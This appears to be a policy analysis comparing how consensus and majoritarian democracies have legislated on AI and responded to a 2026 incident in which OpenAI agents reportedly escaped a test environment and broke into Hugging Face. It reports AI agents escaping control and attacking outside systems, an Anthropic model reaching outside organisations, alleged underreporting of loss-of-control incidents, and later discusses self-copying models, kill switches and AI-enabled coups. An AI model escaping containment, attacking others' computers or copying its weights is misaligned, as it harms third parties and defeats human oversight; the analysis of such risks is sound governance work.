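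The trackers also count different things. Bruegel includes only measures with a stated budget, and warns that the amounts cover different lengths of time. The IEA's *2026 Energy Crisis Policy Response Tracker* (2026) mainly covers energy saving and consumer support. A later update counted 109 countries with such measures, but it gives a request to switch off lights the same weight as a large subsidy. None of the trackers records when a cabinet first discussed a measure or who objected to it, so they cannot separate the decision lag from the delivery lag. Full-year figures for energy use in 2026 will come only after the year ends, and they will reflect prices, weather and factory closures as well as government policy.

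## How governments of both kinds have responded to AI so far

Governments have had years of warning about transformative AI, but none has yet had to deal with it. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, popularised the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, proposed a more exact test, which is whether AI raises world economic growth about tenfold, from 2% to 3% a year to 20% to 30%. AI has not come close to doing that, so governments' responses so far consist of laws made in advance and reactions to smaller incidents.

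The three lags also apply to AI legislation. The recognition lag ends when a government accepts that it needs binding rules, the decision lag when it adopts them, and the delivery lag when officials can enforce them. The starting point is harder to choose than in a bank run. One reasonable choice is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after which many politicians first took an interest in general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task.

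### Five years from proposal to enforcement in the EU

Lijphart used the European Union, though it is not a country, as an example of consensus democracy alongside Switzerland and Belgium. Its executive, the European Commission, has one member from each of the 27 countries, drawn from several parties. Voters elect the European Parliament by proportional representation, and no party has a majority there. Most laws need approval from both the Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. Treaty changes require unanimity, a court can annul laws, and the central bank is independent.

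| Date | Step in the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the act |
| December 2022 | Council agrees its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
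| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |

The whole process took about five years and three months. Reaching a deal took 32 months, formal approval another eight, and the transition period 24.

This is weaker evidence that sharing power is slow than it looks, because the 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of those in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In November of that year, France, Germany and Italy objected, preferring that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three could not block the act alone, because a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries. About three weeks after the objection, negotiators agreed that every developer must document its model, and that developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

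After ChatGPT's release, the EU took about a year to decide on rules for such models and 32 more months to be able to enforce them. Veto players can explain the first delay but little of the second, because legislators chose a long transition so that companies could adapt and the Commission could hire staff. The hiring was modest, and fewer than a third of the employees in the office that enforces these rules worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

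The European Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission links the duties for general-purpose models to recent concerns about cybersecurity and about AI acting outside human control.

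Other parts of the act will take effect later than planned. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to start in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Parliament and the Council accepted these dates before the original deadline. Broad agreement on the act did not make its timetable permanent, but the same institutions postponed the deadline much faster than they had set it.

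### Switzerland, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries

Switzerland has deliberately moved more slowly. In November 2023 the Federal Council ordered an overview of possible approaches, and in February 2025 it decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and change sector-specific laws where necessary, rather than pursue a general AI act. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention requires governments to make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but gives them much more freedom over how to deal with private companies.

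Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025, and the Federal Council told its departments to have a bill ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. Both chambers of parliament must then debate it, and opponents may force a referendum, so new Swiss rules will probably not take effect before 2028. Each of these stages could delay the bill, but the council's seven ministers took 15 months just to choose an approach, before anyone outside the council could block it.

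The EU members on this list only had to appoint national supervisors for rules that already applied to them, by 2 August 2025. Denmark's parliament passed its law that May. Finland's law took effect in January 2026. Sweden's official inquiry did not publish its proposals until October 2025, and the Netherlands also missed the deadline. Norway, which is in the EU's single market but not the EU, published a draft law in June 2025 that would copy the EU's AI Act.

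Denmark and the Netherlands have similar institutions, so the type of democracy cannot explain the gap between them. Dutch ministers knew about the problem. In January 2021 a Dutch cabinet resigned after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and in 2023 the data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms. The collapse of a later cabinet in June 2025, two months before the deadline, probably contributed to the gap. Coalitions fall more often than one-party majorities, and a caretaker cabinet usually leaves major bills to its successor.

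### A promised bill in Britain and a divided United States

Britain's government had the formal power to act quickly, because Labour governed without a coalition partner and had won a majority of more than 170 seats in July 2024. In the King's Speech that month, the government promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had still not published a bill. Ministers had decided to prepare a wider bill that would also deal with copyright, and they worried about driving away investment and diverging from the United States.

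The previous Conservative government acted quickly where it did not need a law. In November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, it founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. Developers give it access voluntarily. Concentrated power helped Britain build expertise early, but it did not produce an enforceable duty.

In the United States, federal and state politicians disagree about who should regulate AI. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That September California adopted its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which since January 2026 has required the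 largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by one Republican and one Democrat in the House to suspend state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that went further. It would give developers a legal duty of care and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed a letter with other organisations asking the Senate to let states set stricter rules than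 Congress.

By the end of September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a separate bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The dispute looks like the veto-player problem that Tsebelis describes, since the people whose consent a bill needs want to move policy in different directions. But Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, so differences between the parties were not the only obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes part of the impasse to Trump's opposition to regulation, and a president who is content with the status quo can block a law as effectively as a coalition partner can.

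In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to remain after the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, though the gains could make a federal standard and tougher oversight more likely.

| Jurisdiction | Kind of system | Where its AI rules stand |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Consensus | Rules for the most powerful models enforceable since August 2026; other duties postponed |
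| Denmark, Finland | Consensus | EU rules, with national supervisors in place since August 2025 and January 2026 |
| Netherlands, Sweden | Consensus | EU rules; both missed the 2025 deadline for naming supervisors |
| Norway | Consensus | Draft law of June 2025 would copy the EU's act |
| Switzerland | Consensus | No general act; consultation on a narrower bill due by the end of 2026 |
| UK | Majoritarian | Bill promised in July 2024, unpublished by early 2026 |
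| US, federal | Majoritarian with divided institutions | No general law on advanced models |
| California | One party controls the legislature and governorship | Reporting and transparency duties since January 2026 |

The strictest rules and some of the slowest lawmaking in the table come from consensus democracies. California adopted its law about nine months after a senator introduced the bill, which supports the case for concentrated power. But its governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, even though he and the legislature's majority belonged to the same party.

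### The break-in at Hugging Face

Legislation can take years without much visible harm, so a sudden incident is a better test of how quickly governments respond. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table counts days from 21 July, when OpenAI announced the incident, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

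| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | METR, an independent evaluator | Publishes its investigation | 41 at most |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Publishes its own detailed report | 36 |
| By 9 September | European Commission | Sends first requests for information to unnamed developers | 50 at most |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Sign voluntary safety commitments | 70 |
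| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | Confirms an investigation | 71 |
| 30 September | California | Serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 71 |
| By 14 October | European Commission | Sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 85 at most |
| 16 November | California | Sues OpenAI | 118 |

**California.** Attorney General Rob Bonta, the state's elected chief legal officer, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed documents. The investigation concerns incidents caused by OpenAI and its models, and his office separately monitors whether the wider AI industry complies with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged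 cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is relying on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, which are much older than its AI act. He is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation, and make the company surrender any profits from the violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

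**Federal authorities.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was also investigating Anthropic and other developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says the investigation opened "this summer", so it may have begun before or after the break-in. A day before the FTC confirmed the investigation, Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed what he called a "morally binding" agreement (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). It commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls and independent audits, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). Trump could reach the agreement quickly because he did not need Congress, but it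 is also easy to abandon.

**The European Commission.** OpenAI announced the break-in less than two weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Early in September, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first requests for information under those powers but did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an investigation. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

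The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, some 19 weeks after the announcement. Part of the difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach, while others involved think they could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legislators included the exemption to protect innovation and could hardly have foreseen a test that attacked outside computers.

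Authorities in the other countries had less legal power to act. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Finnish regulators could not use the Act to fine OpenAI even if they wanted to act first. Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU and had not passed comparable laws by early 2026. All six countries could still investigate a break-in within their borders under ordinary criminal or data protection law.

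### Companies and evaluators moved first

OpenAI and METR had each published an account before any public authority is known to have made a formal demand. OpenAI already had the records and had given METR access to some of them, while Bonta and the Commission had to establish their legal authority, write questions that would stand up in court and wait for answers. According to the California complaint, the break-in lasted about two and a half days. Only the companies concerned could have acted quickly enough to stop it.

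OpenAI gave the first account, but California alleges that it was incomplete, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing after disclosing only 27 to the public. The state also accuses the company of obstruction. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information". These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's numbers are right, the compulsory inquiry revealed more than the voluntary reports, though it took longer.

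OpenAI also took time to establish how far the problem went. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026) reports that by 30 September the company had notified 100 outside organisations of harmful activity by its models. Some of the activity had affected government websites in Australia and the United States. According to the *New York Times*, staff had raised security concerns months before the attack, and managers had ignored them. As in Britain in February 2020, people close to the problem had recognised it before those in charge acted.

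Outside evaluators depend on the companies they examine for access. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with evaluators. One of them had been its contact with METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, for the review of the break-in. The company says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The FTC is also investigating METR along with the developers (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). Evaluators can work faster than a regulator while a company cooperates, but the company can restrict their access, which it cannot lawfully do to a regulator with a subpoena.

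### Type of democracy, location or legal authority

The type of democracy explains little of this pattern. The EU and Switzerland, both consensus systems, are at opposite ends in how strictly they regulate AI developers. Britain's majority government did not use its majority to legislate. The American federal government, with one party controlling the presidency and Congress, relied on a voluntary agreement, while a US state went to court.

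The location of AI developers explains government responses better than the type of democracy does. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's attorney general can subpoena them and sue them in a local court. But the federal government also has authority over these companies and did much less to compel them. Politicians may also be reluctant to restrict domestic developers, because these companies bring investment, tax revenue and an advantage over China. The objections that France, Germany and Italy raised in 2023 are consistent with this, since France and Germany each had a prominent AI developer to protect.

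Legal authority is the explanation that best fits these responses. What a government could do by autumn depended mostly on the laws it already had when the agents escaped. The Commission sent its first questions within 38 days of gaining the power to do so, and California could act under decades-old consumer law. The same was true in 2020, when Norway could close schools under an existing act while Sweden had to write a new one.

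But institutions partly determine legal authority, so this explanation does not rule out an influence from the type of democracy. Andersson and Lindvall's model predicts that power-sharing governments will more readily accept a present sacrifice for a future benefit, and the AI Act looks like such a trade-off. It would be a better example if Switzerland had made the same choice or if the EU had not postponed so many of the duties. The difference may instead come from the size of the EU's market, because companies that accept its rules might leave a smaller country that imposed them.

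One incident involving mainly one company cannot separate these explanations. None of the three public authorities that took the clearest action is a country. They are the EU, the state of California and the FTC, an agency whose investigation began at an uncertain date. California's attorney general is elected and belongs to the party opposed to the president, which gives him a reason to act unrelated to vetoes or headquarters. If the Commission fines OpenAI before a Californian judge rules, the order of the EU and California will change even though their institutions have not.

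## What the crisis evidence implies for transformative AI

In the crises from 1973 to 2026, governments that shared power mostly took their first urgent decisions about as quickly as one-party governments did. Concluding that they could also respond to transformative AI in time requires five further assumptions:

- An AI crisis would leave days or longer, so a cabinet would have time to meet.
- The governing parties would agree that the danger was real, as most did in March 2020.
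- A government could correct a late or mistaken response.
- The government would have power over the company or machines causing the harm.
- Parliaments and courts could take emergency powers back afterwards.

Any of these assumptions could be false for AI. That would not always be a reason to concentrate power, because a prime minister with a large majority could not solve some of the resulting problems either.

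### How much time a government would have

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI announced it only afterwards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and gives no calculation behind the forecast, but he also says that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

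Forecasts of AI progress disagree widely. Amodei thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. Faisal reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. But Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although a month later its chief called AI's contribution a major factor.

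In late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated a 65% chance of a minimal form of human-level AI before 2028. Two days later, in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts concern different events, so both forecasters could be right.

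How soon powerful AI arrives is also a separate question from how long a crisis would last. The times in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the answer depends on the kind of crisis.

| Kind of AI crisis | Time to respond | Closest past case | What would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents spreading through outside computers | Hours to days | Bank failing over a weekend | Whether the developer notices and can shut the system down |
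| Models rapidly improving their successors | Weeks to months | Second wave of COVID-19 | Whether limits already exist and parties keep supporting them |
| Mass loss of jobs, or gradual loss of human control over the economy | Years | Deficits, bank reform | Whether groups can agree on who bears the cost |

When harm unfolds within hours, the number of parties in a cabinet hardly matters, because no cabinet would learn of the danger in time. When it unfolds over months, a few days of bargaining makes little difference. If a measure of AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 4% during a week's delay, while infections that double every three days grow fivefold. The 4% does not measure the added risk, since a model could gain a dangerous capability in that week. But the comparison suggests that ministers should worry less about a few days' delay than about a repeat of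 autumn 2020, when parties stopped agreeing and governments postponed unpopular measures.

The trend may also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score on its capability index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. A government that plans its response time from last year's pace could have about half as long as it expected.

### Whether parties would recognise the same danger

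In March 2020, scenes from Italian hospitals convinced ministers from nearly every party to act. An AI crisis might have no visible victims at first, and the company that caused it would hold most of the evidence. On 29 November 2026, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to Faisal, they told him that no reliable evidence shows current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. A warning about missing evidence is harder to act on than a rising count of patients.

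The rally effect might also be weaker in an AI crisis. Voters tend to support their government against a virus or a foreign enemy, but some would see the suspension of an AI model as an attack on their work or on a successful domestic company. Party politics would therefore plausibly influence the response from the first week, as it did in American states during the pandemic, though no past case can show this. If so, the finding that coalitions caused no measurable delay in March 2020 would be a poor guide. The record of one-party governments would be too, because their members can also disagree about AI. Bipartisan bills and disputes within both American parties suggest that opinion on AI does not yet follow party lines closely.

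### Which mistakes can be undone

A government that suspends a model by mistake can allow it again the next week. The suspension would still do harm, perhaps serious harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model, but most customers could return to it. Waiting too long may lead to harm that the government cannot reverse. For example, nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on thousands of private computers.

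This difference favours acting early and briefly, but not every drastic measure. Ireland introduced its 2008 bank guarantee quickly, but the state bore the consequences for years, whereas Norway's emergency act could last only two months. The better comparison for AI is therefore between temporary orders and permanent commitments, whichever kind of government makes them.

Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His objection applies to a long pause that only democracies observe. It is much weaker against a three-day suspension of one model, although repeated suspensions could add up to a real loss for a country's developers.

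Amodei also believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Someone who shares Mowshowitz's doubts will accept more needless shutdowns than someone who shares Amodei's confidence.

### Power over companies in other countries

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so many governments could decide quickly and still change little. In September, members of Britain's House of Lords called for a legal power to switch off powerful AI systems in the country, which they described as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government refused within about a week. It said that blocking a model in Britain would do little while others could still use or build it elsewhere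 (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, quoting the BBC).

That reasoning is sound for a model that attacks computers across borders, but weaker for one that a country's own hospitals, banks and ministries use, because switching it off locally would remove a local danger. Britain is also better placed than most countries, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

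A small consensus democracy can have influence far beyond its size if it controls something others need, as the Netherlands does. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, including those that train leading AI models. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let a licence to ship one of these machines to China lapse, and it has not allowed such a sale since. On 8 March 2023 a four-party coalition announced that it would also control some of the older immersion machines. It imposed these controls by ministerial regulation, which needed no vote in parliament.

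The regulation took effect on 1 September, almost a year after the United States tightened its own export rules. Chinese customers bought heavily in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, although ASML said much of this came from older orders. In this case, the delay between announcement and effect probably did more harm than any bargaining among the coalition parties.

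Dutch influence also depended partly on the United States, which pressed for the controls and could have restricted some of the machines itself because they contain American technology. Export controls limit how many advanced chips a country can make in later years, but they cannot stop a model that is already running. A country in the Dutch position can therefore do much to shape AI over the next five years but little in a crisis that unfolds over days.

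Other countries could pool what influence they have. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, finds that middle powers, countries smaller than the US and China, increasingly see a need to cooperate, and it urges Britain to help. But global guardrails against losing control of AI still need American and Chinese support, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

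### Deciding in an emergency and preparing for one

In an emergency, an official or minister must be able to give an order within hours or days. Long before that, the state has to hire people who understand the AI systems, get them access and agree on what evidence would justify an order. Andersson and Lindvall's investment model predicts that power-sharing countries will do more of this preparation.

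The evidence on AI does not clearly support that prediction. In April 2023 Britain's one-party government set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, months before the EU agreed on its AI Act. Labour kept the institute after it won power in 2024. The investment model would predict trouble only where rival parties want different things from a policy, and British parties mostly agreed about testing advanced models. The EU instead wrote legal duties first and hired the staff to enforce them later.

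Researchers have begun to work out what preparation would involve. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines how well the American government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, covers loss of control in more detail. It divides the work into detecting warning signs, passing them to people who can act, and containing the system.

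These stages correspond roughly to the recognition, decision and delivery lags. Detection and containment depend on technical staff and access to the developer's records, which extra powers for a prime minister would not provide. Judging by February 2020, most of the time would be lost in detection.

Developers could supply some of that evidence in advance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI's longer-term goal is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. If regulators held such documents before a crisis, they would not have to spend the first week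 asking for them, as the European Commission had to after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Powers with agreed triggers

Within two days of OpenAI announcing the break-in, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would make the largest AI companies build a way to shut their models down (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). In November, California published recommendations that would allow emergency shutdowns. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, none of the three proposals it examined that month, in California and Congress, had become law.

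In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that these plans leave it dangerously unclear who would give the shutdown order, what exactly would stop, and what would justify it. Bureau of AI points out that an untested shutdown procedure may not work.

A law could answer these questions by listing events in advance. For example, it might allow a suspension if a developer loses control of agents outside its own computers, if a model copies its weights without permission, or if a company refuses to let inspectors examine a serious incident. Ministers would then argue only about whether the event had happened. The list would miss dangers nobody foresaw, so it would work best alongside a broader clause with stricter limits.

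The pandemic laws offer some of those limits. A suspension order could expire after a week unless parliament extended it, which would reassure a coalition partner who feared it would become permanent. A third of parliament could have the right to end it, as in Norway. Several bodies could each have the power to order a short suspension, while a longer one would need them all to agree. This arrangement would use the advantages of several authorities in the first days and of several veto players later. It would also produce more false alarms, so the first suspension would have to be short.

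Standing expert bodies would decide whether a trigger had been met. The EU already has a panel of independent scientists who can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous general-purpose model. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check a developer's practices from inside, as bank supervisors do. Anthropic has committed to this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House's voluntary September agreement also covers oversight by company boards, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill could lose it during a crisis, when it matters most.

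Britain wants countries to make commitments before a crisis. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency before it introduces its own AI law. Burnham calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact, and Faisal reports that it would contain four guardrails to keep humans in control. The 2026 emergency oil release suggests that such an agreement can work quickly if governments have already settled what each will contribute. It also suggests a weakness in Britain's plan to wait for an agreement, because 18 other countries, the EU and the African Union would have to agree while Britain has no AI law of its own to fall back on. China and the United States have taken a smaller step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

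### Limits on capability

The most ambitious proposal would set the thresholds for the whole industry. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before crossing each limit.

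Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that did not. They do say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI wants shared rules partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

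The measure they suggest, perplexity, comes from a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a week earlier (Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). A model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. If it gives the correct word a probability p, its loss for that word is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a lower score means a better model. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed each time among four equally likely words.

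Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after the first stage of training. Developers could easily game it. The limit would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, so models could become more capable without crossing it. These are strong objections to relying on a single score, but they do not rule out agreed limits if evaluators can use several measures.

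Amodei would limit speed as well as capability. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five elements for a law on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and a slower pace of development overall. The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

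A waiting period is probably easier to check than a capability score, because inspectors would look mainly at dates and at how the company used the model. It would also give governments time to respond. Judging by March 2020, any of the parliaments in this comparison could pass an urgent law in 60 days, although 14 days would be tight for some.

Agreed limits would change the effect of veto players. Normally a government needs everyone's consent to impose a restriction, so one reluctant party can block it. If a limit already applies and everyone must agree to lift it, the same party can keep it in place. This inference from Tsebelis's theory suggests that a power-sharing system would then be more cautious than a majoritarian one. But IEA members have never used their treaty's rule for starting emergency measures automatically, and governments and companies might likewise find reasons to set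 a limit aside once it became expensive.

Companies may also be unable to agree on limits without government help. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without it, since competitors who agree to slow down may violate competition law. American developers might therefore need help from Congress, where bills on AI safety have already stalled.

### A strong executive and the risk of keeping it

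Those who want a strong executive can argue that an AI emergency might leave only hours to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have to take charge of developing superintelligence, partly because the technology needs a reliable chain of command. On this view, consulting several parties risks leaks as well as delay, and a president who gives the order alone is easier to hold responsible for it. The argument is strongest when one person must choose between two bad options within hours.

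The opposite fear is that AI would make concentrated power hard to take back. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into widely used systems, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports a similar worry from the head of OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls a future with widely distributed power the safer one. OpenAI would be among the most powerful companies in such a future, so its statements are weaker evidence than its willingness to accept outside limits would be.

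This fear complicates the lesson from emergency law. Countries could safely let ministers act first because courts, legislatures and regional governments could stop them later, and because emergency orders needed thousands of people to carry them out. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, though many did not during the Danish mink cull. A government that relied on obedient AI systems would need fewer people to cooperate, so review after the fact might come too late. No past crisis tests this, since no government has had such systems.

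The two concerns conflict less if the law separates the power to stop a system from the power to use it. A minister who can suspend a model for a week gains no new means of watching or coercing anyone, whereas one who can take over the model, direct its developers or keep its abilities secret gains a great deal of power. It seems reasonable, though this is a judgement and not a finding, to let one person or a very small group suspend a model and to require approval from several parties, a court and parliament for the wider powers. An executive could still misuse the power to suspend, for example by suspending a model that its opponents relied on before an election, so even a short suspension needs a public explanation and a quick court review.

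### Seventy-two hours to suspend a model

Suppose that on a Friday evening independent evaluators warn that a widely used American model is copying itself onto outside computers. They ask governments to suspend the model by Monday evening, and the developer refuses to suspend it. No government has faced this, so the answers below are inferred from existing law and how cabinets behaved in earlier crises.

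| | Switzerland | Netherlands | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order it | Federal Council, by majority | European Commission for the model, Dutch ministers for emergency measures | A senior minister, or the king on ministers' advice | President or agencies, or a court at a state's request |
| Likeliest legal basis | Emergency clause of the constitution | AI Act, or Dutch emergency statutes | Civil Contingencies Act | Unclear at federal level; consumer law in California |
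| Parliament's role before the order | Committees consulted, perhaps within hours | None | None | None |
| Likely time to an order | One to two days | One to three days for ministers, uncertain for the Commission | One to two days | One to three days for a court |
| Who would have to obey | Firms in Switzerland | Developer's EU business, firms in the Netherlands | Firms in Britain | The developer itself |

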